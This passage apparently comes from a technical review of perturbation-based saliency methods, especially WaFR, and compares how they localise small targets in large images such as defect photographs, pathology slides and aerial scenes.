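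$$I(A,B) = \Delta(A \cup B) - \Delta(A) - \Delta(B).$$

Their example is a kitchen with a microwave and an oven. Suppose that hiding either one lowers the score by 0.1 but hiding both lowers it by 0.8, so $I = 0.6$. Hiding a kettle elsewhere lowers it by 0.5. A mid-range or quarter-of-maximum threshold would keep the kettle and discard the microwave and the oven, although together they matter more than the kettle. The two forks are an extreme case, with individual drops of zero and $I = 1$.

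The opposite interaction, where the model needs both objects, causes less trouble because hiding either one removes the whole score, so the search finds both. Danese and colleagues tested this with an artificial model whose score was the lowest of 16 targets' scores. WaFR found 98.8% of the targets in an average of 591 passes. Searches that remove one region at a time are therefore good at finding evidence the model needs but poor at finding evidence that has a substitute.

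### Hiding several regions at once

Random masks can reveal redundant evidence because some hide all the copies. Cooper and colleagues say that RISE would capture joint effects with enough masks, but the number needed rises quickly. Suppose any one copy is enough for a score of 1, each copy lies in a different patch, and a mask hides each patch independently with probability 1/2. The table shows what WaFR's 127 masks could detect.

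| Copies | Drop from hiding one copy | Mean score with a given copy visible, minus mean score with it hidden | Masks out of 127 that hide every copy |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.5 | 32 |
| 4 | 0 | 0.125 | 8 |
| 8 | 0 | 0.008 | 0.5 |

Each additional copy halves the number of useful masks. The regression also can't determine where in a patch a copy is, and each patch is 128 pixels wide in an image 2,048 pixels wide.

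Testing combinations systematically takes even more passes. WaFR's first 16 squares form 120 pairs. Testing these would be enough to detect two copies in different squares, but detecting four copies would require testing 1,820 groups of four. MoXI, a method that selects groups of patches by how they interact, took 19,306 passes per image when Danese and colleagues ran it. That number corresponds to 196 patches, each about 146 pixels wide in an image 2,048 pixels wide.

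Another option is to keep the first copy hidden after finding it and run the search again. This takes one complete search per copy, and it works only if the first search finds something. The second search also explains the model's response to an altered photograph rather than the original.

Shapley values assign credit to both copies, as with the two dogs in the earlier four-quadrant example. However, h-Shap needs 16 passes to split a square, compared with four for WaFR, and it can still discard a copy when it applies its threshold.

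### Which objects pass the threshold

Suppose four squares cause drops of 0.6, 0.2, 0.1 and 0, and the model is additive, so these are also their Shapley values. The table compares the three methods' rules, treating the drops as the values HiPe would compare. It also includes a second set of drops in which three squares are almost equally important.

| Rule | Threshold for 0.6, 0.2, 0.1, 0 | Kept | Threshold for 0.60, 0.59, 0.58, 0 | Kept |
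|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mid-range (HiPe) | 0.30 | 0.6 | 0.30 | 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 |
| Quarter of the maximum (WaFR) | 0.15 | 0.6, 0.2 | 0.15 | 0.60, 0.59, 0.58 |
| 70th percentile (h-Shap) | 0.24 | 0.6 | 0.591 | 0.60 |

In the first set, the mid-range and the percentile discard a third of the total evidence, and the quarter-of-maximum rule discards a ninth. In the second set, the mid-range and quarter-of-maximum rules keep all three important squares, but the percentile still keeps only one. The percentile limits how many squares pass, however strong they are. (The percentiles here use the common method of interpolating between ranked values.)

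h-Shap can miss one of several copies of an object even when the quadrant containing it has a positive Shapley value. The percentile version of the algorithm, from Teneggi and colleagues, keeps any quadrant whose value reaches the threshold. If two quadrants with dogs each have a value of 0.5 and the others have 0, the threshold is 0.5 and h-Shap keeps both dogs. If a real network gives the two quadrants values of 0.52 and 0.48, the threshold is 0.484 and h-Shap discards the second dog.

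Whenever the largest of the four values is unique, only that quadrant passes. The search then compares four new values at the next depth, so it can follow a single quadrant all the way down. The runs by Danese and colleagues, which used the 70th percentile, fit this pattern. On the 2,048-pixel-wide image they timed, h-Shap took 64 passes, exactly enough to split one square at each of four depths.

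Setting h-Shap's threshold to zero would keep both dogs, but in a real network it would also keep regions with tiny positive values from background noise. Examining each of these regions takes another 16 passes through the network.

WaFR's threshold is easier to lower. With a threshold of a tenth of the maximum instead of a quarter, WaFR would keep the 0.6, 0.2 and 0.1 squares in the first example. On VisA, as on the artificial scenes, this change increased the number of passes (from 236 to 329 on average) without improving Deletion. Raising the threshold to half or three-quarters of the maximum saved few passes and made Deletion slightly worse on artificial scenes.

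These tests provide little evidence about whether a lower threshold recovers weaker objects. The artificial scenes had one target each, and Danese and colleagues counted only the largest connected defect in each industrial photograph as the target. Finding a second, fainter defect would therefore not have improved a localisation score.

### Evidence for and against the class

Suppose that a fork raises the "fork" score by 1.0 and a spoon beside it lowers the score by 1.0. A large square that covers both causes a drop of

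$$\Delta = 1.0 - 1.0 = 0,$$

so all the hierarchical methods may discard it. Smaller windows would have found a drop of 1.0 at the fork and −1.0 at the spoon. An unsuitable baseline can have a similar effect if the replacement pixels themselves raise or lower the score.

WaFR uses absolute drops, which helps only when the two effects don't cancel exactly, since otherwise the drop is zero. If the spoon lowers the score by 1.5, for example, hiding the square raises the score by 0.5, so $\Delta = -0.5$. HiPe ignores this square because it counts only positive drops. WaFR splits the square unless another square causes an absolute drop of 2.0 or more, and then finds the fork once the two objects are in different squares.

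Using absolute drops also means running passes on squares that contain only evidence against the class. WaFR's rule for whole slides ignores negative drops, so it avoids these passes but loses the protection against partial cancellation.

Shapley values don't solve the problem either. In an additive model, the value of a square is the sum of the values of its parts, so the fork and the spoon still cancel. The guarantees for h-Shap don't cover this case, because they assume that no part of the image is evidence against the class.

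If the objects' effects cancel exactly, the initial regions must be small enough to separate them. Starting WaFR with an 8 × 8 grid instead of a 4 × 4 grid would take 64 passes instead of 16, and a 16 × 16 grid would take 256. WaFR's random masks already divide the image into a 16 × 16 grid of patches, so the regression may detect the fork and the spoon if they lie in different patches. At $L = 8{,}192$, however, each patch is 512 pixels wide and could easily contain both.

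### Targets on the corner of four squares

A target centred where four squares meet has a quarter of its area in each. In the additive model, with a total score of 1.0, perturbing any one of these squares lowers the score by 0.25. If nothing else affects the score, all four squares pass WaFR's threshold, and the search follows four branches instead of one. If each branch splits one square per level, this raises the maximum number of search passes from 49 to 145 in an image 8,192 pixels wide.

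The target can disappear if there is a stronger object elsewhere. Suppose an object inside a single square causes a drop of 1.2. WaFR's threshold is then 0.3, so WaFR discards all four parts of the target, although the whole target contributes almost as much as the other object.

A saturated model can cause the same failure without a competing object. If half the target is enough for the full score, hiding any one quarter doesn't change the score. A target in the exact centre of the image lies on a region corner at every depth, so the search would never find it.

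Danese and colleagues tested the effect of grid boundaries in artificial scenes 2,048 pixels wide. They shifted one target by 0, 1/8, 1/4 or 1/2 of its side length relative to the corner where four grid squares meet. With no shift, the target lines up with the grid, and with a shift of 1/2, its centre is on the corner. WaFR scored 1.000 on the Pointing Game at every position and took 201 to 270 passes. The table gives the AUROC.

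| Shift, as a fraction of the target's side | WaFR | h-Shap |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 0.885 |
| 1/8 | 0.951 | 0.782 |
| 1/4 | 0.900 | 0.693 |
| 1/2 | 0.995 | 0.522 |

WaFR did worse with the smaller shifts than with the target centred on the corner, possibly because the smaller shifts divide the target unequally. A shift of 1/8 produces pieces with 77%, 11%, 11% and 2% of the target's area. In the additive model, only the largest of these passes WaFR's threshold, whereas four equal pieces would all pass. The missing pieces don't affect the Pointing Game score, which depends only on the highest-ranked pixel.

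h-Shap's AUROC falls almost to the level of a random map, probably because the percentile tends to keep only one of the four quadrants. h-Shap then hides everything outside that quadrant, so the network has to recognise the target from a fragment.

The result for WaFR is reassuring for networks like these, whose output falls when part of the target is hidden. But each scene had only one target, so the test doesn't show what happens when a stronger object raises the threshold.

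HiPe's overlapping blocks are a more direct solution, because a small enough target always fits completely inside one of them. They take about three times as many passes as separate blocks on an 8 × 8 grid and almost four times as many on finer grids. Averaging maps from shifted grids, which Teneggi and colleagues suggest for h-Shap, repeats the whole search for every shift, so four positions would take about four times as many passes.

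## How localisation changes with target size and image size

A saliency method can miss small targets and lose little in its test scores, because common measures also have size limits. Danese and colleagues adjusted several measures before comparing WaFR with twelve other perturbation-based methods on images from 224 to 110,848 pixels wide. WaFR is their own method, so the details of the set-up matter.

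### What the measures can hide

Deletion usually removes 1% of the pixels at a time, so a small target can disappear in the first step even in a photograph 224 pixels wide. At $L = 8{,}192$, each step removes 671,089 pixels, the area of a square 819 pixels wide. A map that ranks a 16-pixel target first can then score the same as one that ranks it anywhere in the top 1%.

For large images, Danese and colleagues therefore remove pixels in steps that grow geometrically, starting with $2^{-18}$ of the image. At $L = 8{,}192$, the first step removes 256 pixels, the area of a 16 × 16-pixel target. They plot the remaining score against the logarithm of the removed fraction, so each doubling of the removed area counts equally. The area under this curve is log-scale Deletion, and lower is better.

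The original Pointing Game counts a hit if the highest-scoring pixel lies within 15 pixels of the target. This tolerance effectively makes a target 16 pixels wide about 7.5 times as large in area, but a target 256 pixels wide only a quarter larger. Danese and colleagues drop the tolerance and break ties at random. If any tied pixel on the target counted as a hit, a completely uniform map would score 100%.

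EPG has a different weakness, because it depends on where zero falls in a map's scores. Suppose the target's box covers 1% of the image, and the map's score is 1.0 inside the box and 0.5 everywhere else. Only 2% of the positive score is in the box. Subtracting 0.5 everywhere raises EPG to 100% without changing the ranking of the pixels.

On VisA, the dataset of industrial defects, RISE had an EPG of 0.021, barely above the 0.019 of a random map. Danese and colleagues then kept only the highest-scoring pixels of every map and set the rest to zero.

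| Method | EPG, full map | Top 10% of pixels | Top 1% | Top 0.1% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RISE | 0.021 | 0.122 | 0.405 | 0.585 |
| LIME | 0.056 | 0.092 | 0.257 | 0.413 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.377 | 0.384 | 0.448 | 0.514 |
| h-Shap | 0.429 | 0.429 | 0.428 | 0.428 |
| WaFR | 0.648 | 0.648 | 0.649 | 0.658 |

WaFR performs best in every column, but its lead over RISE falls from 0.627 to 0.073. Most of the original gap came from the background level in RISE's maps, not from errors in location.

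AUROC uses only the ranking of the pixels, so it doesn't depend on the background level. Danese and colleagues compare the target only with its surroundings so that millions of distant background pixels can't dominate the result. For a square target, the comparison area is nine times as wide as the target. A map that marks both the target and something far away can therefore have a perfect AUROC.

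### A 32-pixel target in larger and larger images

In the artificial scenes with a checkerboard target, the target stays the same size in pixels while the image grows. Danese and colleagues trained five networks and tested eight combinations of network and target size. Each network had to reach at least 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity at every image size in its range. Because the network often changes along with the target size, differences between target sizes may be partly due to differences between networks. Comparisons across image sizes for a single network are easier to interpret.

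The next table gives the AUROC for one network and a 32-pixel target. Each method except WaFR uses the settings that its authors recommend.

| Image side $L$ | Occlusion | KernelSHAP | h-Shap | LIME | RISE | WaFR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 256 | 0.963 | 0.962 | 0.624 | 0.925 | 0.999 | 0.997 |
| 512 | 0.953 | 0.947 | 0.773 | 0.948 | 0.999 | 0.996 |
| 1,024 | 0.823 | 0.819 | 0.867 | 0.918 | 0.994 | 0.991 |
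| 2,048 | 0.648 | 0.678 | 0.850 | 0.947 | 0.987 | 0.984 |
| 4,096 | 0.500 | 0.573 | 0.728 | 0.944 | 0.980 | 0.978 |

Occlusion's windows are one seventh as wide as the image, so they grow with it, from 37 to 585 pixels. The smaller images are crops around the centre of the larger ones, and the target has to fit in the smallest crop. In the 4,096-pixel image, the target and its comparison area therefore lie inside the middle window. All their pixels get the same score, so the AUROC can only be 0.500.

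This decline results from the recommended settings, which also fix the number of cells for RISE, HSIC and Sobol. With 32-pixel windows, occlusion would need 16,385 passes at $L = 4{,}096$.

h-Shap does best in the middle of the range. It took 64 passes, enough for four splits, at several very different image sizes. If it always stopped there, its smallest region is one sixteenth of the image wide, or 16, 32, 64, 128 and 256 pixels in the five rows. Its AUROC peaks when this region is twice as wide as the target. A smaller region shows the network only a fragment of the checkerboard, and a larger one can't show where in the region the checkerboard is.

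RISE scores slightly higher than WaFR in every row, but its 4,096 masks require more than 20 times as many passes. Even with that many masks, RISE scored lower than WaFR on three of the networks tested at 8,192 pixels, with an AUROC of 0.702 to 0.934 compared with 0.978 to 0.989 for WaFR.

### The same number of forward passes

Danese and colleagues also gave the other methods about as many passes as WaFR used. The table shows the Pointing Game scores on the artificial scenes. Most of the scores for the other methods come from subtracting a published difference from WaFR's score, so they are approximate.

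| Image side $L$ | Average passes | WaFR | HiPe | RISE | LIME | Occlusion | KernelSHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 512 | 175 | 0.996 | 0.999 | 0.98 | 0.35 | 0.47 | 0.17 |
| 1,024 | 191 | 0.996 | 0.55 | 0.82 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 0.09 |
| 2,048 | 220 | 0.996 | 0.50 | 0.73 | 0.47 | 0.24 | 0.07 |
| 4,096 | 224 | 0.995 | 0.31 | 0.51 | 0.46 | 0.12 | 0.02 |
| 8,192 | 195 | 1.000 | 0.036 | 0.250 | 0.49 | 0.01 | 0.00 |

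At 512 pixels, HiPe found the target slightly more often than WaFR, a statistically significant difference. At 8,192 pixels, HiPe almost always missed the target.

HiPe probably ran out of passes. On an image 512 pixels wide, its first grid has 64 overlapping blocks, which leaves 111 of the 175 passes for finer grids. At $L = 8{,}192$, the first grid takes 144 passes with blocks about 1,260 pixels wide, which leaves only 51. HiPe then needs eight more grids to reach blocks about 5 pixels wide, and the earlier count for a tiny target required at least 25 passes per grid. Cooper and colleagues say that HiPe can capture features as small as 2 by 2 pixels, but it must reach its last grid to do so. The result therefore shows what HiPe finds in only 175 passes. WaFR starts with only 16 squares, whatever the size of the image, so it has more passes left for smaller squares.

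RISE has fewer informative masks at larger sizes. At 512 pixels, about 38 of its 175 masks can separate the target from a spot 32 pixels to its right. At 8,192 pixels, only about 3 of 195 can, so much of the ranking near the target is due to chance.

LIME behaves differently, missing the target in about half the scenes or more at every size but improving somewhat as the image grows. Danese and colleagues don't explain why, and the improvement is more puzzling because they list 50 superpixels from the same algorithm for both LIME and KernelSHAP. At $L = 8{,}192$, even the largest targets, 256 pixels wide, would fill only 5% of an average superpixel. Breaking ties at random would give a hit rate of at most 5%, whereas LIME's is 49%.

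LIME's highest-scoring superpixels must therefore have been much smaller than average. Some of them may have followed the edges of the checkerboard, which would make image size matter less. But then KernelSHAP should have benefited too, unless its superpixels were different, perhaps because of other segmentation settings. The EPG of LIME's maps was also close to zero from 2,048 pixels upwards, so nearly all their positive score lay outside the target even when the highest-scoring pixel was on it.

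Larger images are also harder for a reason unrelated to region size, because they contain more distracting patterns. The scenes average 1.5 of these per 512 by 512 pixels, which is fewer than one in the smallest image but about 384 in the largest, so a method has many more chances to mark the wrong pattern. Each combination had only 10 to 30 scenes at 8,192 pixels, compared with 30 at 2,048 and 4,096 pixels and 100 to 250 at 1,024 pixels or less. Most of the differences at 8,192 pixels are too large for the small number of scenes to matter.

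WaFR has no clear lead on small images. On 1,000 ImageNet photographs 224 pixels wide, with a ResNet-50, RISE and PartitionSHAP had better Insertion scores than WaFR (0.736 and 0.734 against 0.717). PartitionSHAP was also slightly better on Deletion (0.066 against 0.069), but WaFR had the highest µ-Fidelity. WaFR doesn't use its search at this size.

### Defects on manufactured objects

Real defects are a harder test than checkerboards, which have sharp outlines and which the network was trained to find. Danese and colleagues used 100 photographs from VisA and 92 from Real-IAD, with a separate classifier for each type of product. They cut nested squares from each photograph, from 512 pixels wide up to 1,168 for VisA and 2,992 for Real-IAD. The smallest square contains the whole defect, so the target stays the same size as the image grows, as in the artificial scenes.

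The table gives averages over all image sizes. It includes a "centre map", a blurred spot in the middle of the image that does not depend on the classifier. The last two columns are for crops of pathology slides.

| Method | VisA, AUROC | VisA, EPG | Real-IAD, AUROC | Real-IAD, EPG | Tissue, AUROC | Tissue, EPG |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Centre map | 0.688 | 0.034 | 0.671 | 0.047 | 0.681 | 0.083 |
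| Occlusion | 0.769 | 0.237 | 0.823 | 0.298 | 0.568 | 0.120 |
| RISE | 0.923 | 0.021 | 0.959 | 0.031 | 0.620 | 0.049 |
| Sobol | 0.886 | 0.271 | 0.917 | 0.376 | 0.752 | 0.157 |
| h-Shap | 0.652 | 0.429 | 0.664 | 0.357 | 0.560 | 0.185 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.825 | 0.377 | 0.874 | 0.745 | 0.697 | 0.244 |
| WaFR | 0.919 | 0.648 | 0.957 | 0.895 | 0.684 | 0.220 |

RISE is as good as WaFR by AUROC on both defect datasets, and its AUROC on Real-IAD stays above 0.93 at every image size. The methods differ in how precisely they place the peak. Their Pointing Game scores are similar at 512 pixels, but WaFR leads by 0.090 at 1,024 pixels, 0.118 at 2,048 and 0.291 at 2,992. Either method can show roughly where a defect is, but WaFR is better for finding the exact spot in a large photograph.

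Scores for other fixed-grid methods fell much more. Between the smallest and largest Real-IAD images, HSIC's Pointing Game score fell from 0.63 to 0.07 and occlusion's EPG fell from 0.566 to 0.086. WaFR's Pointing Game score stayed between 0.79 and 0.86.

More passes alone don't seem to solve this. Danese and colleagues ran RISE, HSIC and KernelSHAP with 512 to 2,048 passes on images 2,048 pixels wide, and the methods' Pointing Game and EPG scores hardly changed. Those runs didn't combine a finer grid with the larger budgets, so they don't show how well RISE would do with both.

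They also checked whether WaFR's lead comes from its baseline. When occlusion, KernelSHAP, RISE and HiPe used WaFR's baseline, their EPG changed by between −0.04 and 0.06. WaFR still had the higher EPG in all 12 comparisons across the two defect datasets and the tissue crops.

HiPe had no limit on its passes in another set of runs, which is a fairer test of what it can find.

| Images | Median passes, HiPe | Median passes, WaFR | Pointing Game, HiPe | Pointing Game, WaFR | AUROC, HiPe | AUROC, WaFR |
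|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| VisA | 586 | 208 | 0.456 | 0.660 | 0.904 | 0.919 |
| Real-IAD | 925 | 224 | 0.619 | 0.821 | 0.953 | 0.957 |
| Tissue crops | 1,661 | 356 | 0.442 | 0.584 | 0.688 | 0.684 |

None of the differences in AUROC is statistically significant, so with enough passes, HiPe finds the right area about as well as WaFR. But its highest pixel is on the defect or lesion less often than WaFR's, possibly because HiPe keeps adding the drops from coarse blocks to its map, which broadens the peak.

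### Tumours in tissue crops

The tissue crops come from CAMELYON16, a collection of lymph-node slides with annotated tumours, and are 512 to 8,192 pixels wide. The targets change along with the image size here, because Danese and colleagues use a crop size only if the whole lesion fits, so the larger sizes also include larger lesions. They use only 20 crops at 8,192 pixels.

No method does very well, perhaps partly because the annotated lesions don't match the evidence the classifier uses. WaFR's AUROC of 0.684 is close to the centre map's 0.681, while Sobol and ShapBPT reach 0.752 and 0.739. WaFR differs more clearly from the centre map on EPG, and WaFR's Pointing Game score is between 0.52 and 0.64 at every size.

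On the crops that both methods explained, WaFR's EPG was 0.035 higher than PartitionSHAP's, a difference that isn't statistically significant. PartitionSHAP has the highest average EPG in the table, at 0.244 against 0.220 for WaFR, but it ran only on the crops 512 and 1,024 pixels wide. WaFR's average also includes the larger crops, where its EPG is lower. WaFR's main advantage here is that it does about as well with far less computation, since PartitionSHAP used up to 5,000 passes.

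When the other methods were matched to WaFR in number of passes, WaFR scored higher in 79 of 80 comparisons on the Pointing Game and EPG. The exception was again HiPe at 512 pixels, which scored 0.010 higher than WaFR on the Pointing Game.

### Whole pathology slides

Whole slides from the same collection have up to 5.5 billion pixels. WaFR's search stops at single tiles, 224 pixels wide, so localisation here means finding the right tile. The Pointing Game counts a hit only if the highest-ranked tile is at least half tumour. The test excludes four of the 49 tumour slides because they have no such tile, so it leaves out some of the smallest tumours.

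Danese and colleagues ran every method in the next table with masks made of whole tiles and with stored tile features.

| Method | AUROC | Pointing Game | Median passes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.624 | 0.12 | 50 |
| PartitionSHAP | 0.736 | 0.02 | 500 |
| RISE | 0.784 | 0.18 | 4,096 |
| HSIC | 0.796 | 0.18 | 4,096 |
| LIME | 0.815 | 0.19 | 1,000 |
| h-Shap | 0.917 | 0.02 | 24,151 |
| WaFR | 0.949 | 0.89 | 178 |

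h-Shap has the second-highest AUROC and one of the lowest Pointing Game scores. This is probably an effect of comparing the tumour only with nearby tissue. h-Shap gives all the regions it keeps the same score, so if it keeps the tumour along with many tiles elsewhere on the slide, its AUROC stays high but a random choice among the tied tiles usually misses. h-Shap also finished only 31 of the 45 slides within a limit of 40,000 passes.

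Some methods couldn't run at all. ShapBPT, for example, would have needed about 1.8 terabytes of memory to build its tree.

HiPe required by far the most computation. Without a limit, it took a median of 88,997 passes on 20 slides, compared with 176 for WaFR. Its counts ranged from 13,881 to nearly 2.4 million, which took about 14 hours. Slides without tumour could also be slow, and one took 1.7 million passes. On the ten slides with tumours, HiPe's AUROC was 0.870 and WaFR's was 0.947, but with so few slides the difference wasn't statistically significant. HiPe's highest-ranked tile was on tumour in nine of the ten.

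The compute comparison is somewhat unfair to HiPe. A slide of 5.5 billion pixels has only about 110,000 tiles, so a search that took 2.4 million passes must have gone on to blocks much smaller than a tile. Neither the AUROC nor the Pointing Game measures that extra detail. A version of HiPe that stopped at single tiles would need less compute, though probably still much more than WaFR.

Some methods with access to the network's internals located the tumours better than WaFR. Grad-CAM's AUROC was 0.993, and it beat WaFR on 42 of the 45 slides. It also had better Deletion scores, so its maps seem more faithful to the classifier as well as closer to the annotations. A plain gradient map had a similar AUROC of 0.994, but Integrated Gradients scored only 0.392 on the ten slides where it ran.

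A second collection, CAMELYON17, allows a direct comparison by target size. Danese and colleagues explained the same classifier on 50 slides from five hospitals, 35 of which had a tile that was at least half tumour. Grouped by largest tumour deposit, the 16 slides with deposits over 2 mm had an average AUROC of 0.980 with WaFR, and the 18 with deposits of 0.2 to 2 mm had 0.918. At half a micrometre per pixel, 2 mm spans about 18 tiles and 0.2 mm about two. WaFR too was therefore less accurate on smaller tumours, but the classifier may be the cause, since the slides weren't limited to those where it detected the tumour.

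WaFR's Pointing Game score on these slides was 0.714, lower than on CAMELYON16. h-Shap, RISE and occlusion scored between 0.03 and 0.07.

### Small objects in aerial photographs

Danese and colleagues also tested WaFR on an object detector, using 20 aerial and satellite photographs from the DOTA dataset in which the objects are small compared with the image. The longest side of each photograph is between 4,654 and 7,297 pixels. The objects have a median length of 124 pixels, and four are under 30 pixels.

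The detector, a version of YOLO11, processes a photograph in overlapping patches 1,024 pixels wide. The methods in this test explain the highest score that the detector gives to a class anywhere in the photograph, whereas D-RISE explains a particular box. WaFR ran with the same settings as before.

| Method | AUROC | Pointing Game | EPG | Median passes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occlusion | 0.857 | 0.055 | 0.037 | 50 |
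| h-Shap | 0.759 | 0.105 | 0.027 | 64 |
| KernelSHAP | 0.938 | 0.020 | 0.031 | 1,002 |
| LIME | 0.800 | 0.467 | 0.009 | 1,000 |
| RISE | 0.927 | 0.250 | 0.005 | 4,096 |
| WaFR | 0.975 | 0.720 | 0.533 | 310 |
| Integrated Gradients | 0.494 | 0.800 | 0.195 | 51 |

WaFR did better than every other perturbation-based method on all three measures. KernelSHAP's low Pointing Game score is about what would be expected from the size of its superpixels. In a photograph 6,000 pixels wide, a 124 by 124 pixel object fills about 2% of an average superpixel, and KernelSHAP scored a hit 2% of the time. LIME again did much better than would be expected from this calculation.

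Integrated Gradients, which needs access to the detector's gradients, hit an object more often than WaFR. With 20 photographs, the difference could easily be due to chance. The AUROC of Integrated Gradients was no better than a random map's. Only the patch with the highest score affects the output, so the gradient is zero everywhere else, and the map leaves out all other objects of the same class.

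The same maximum could cause problems for WaFR when several objects score almost equally, as with the two forks. Danese and colleagues chose photographs with only one to three objects of the class being explained, so a photograph of a car park with hundreds of cars would be a much harder test.
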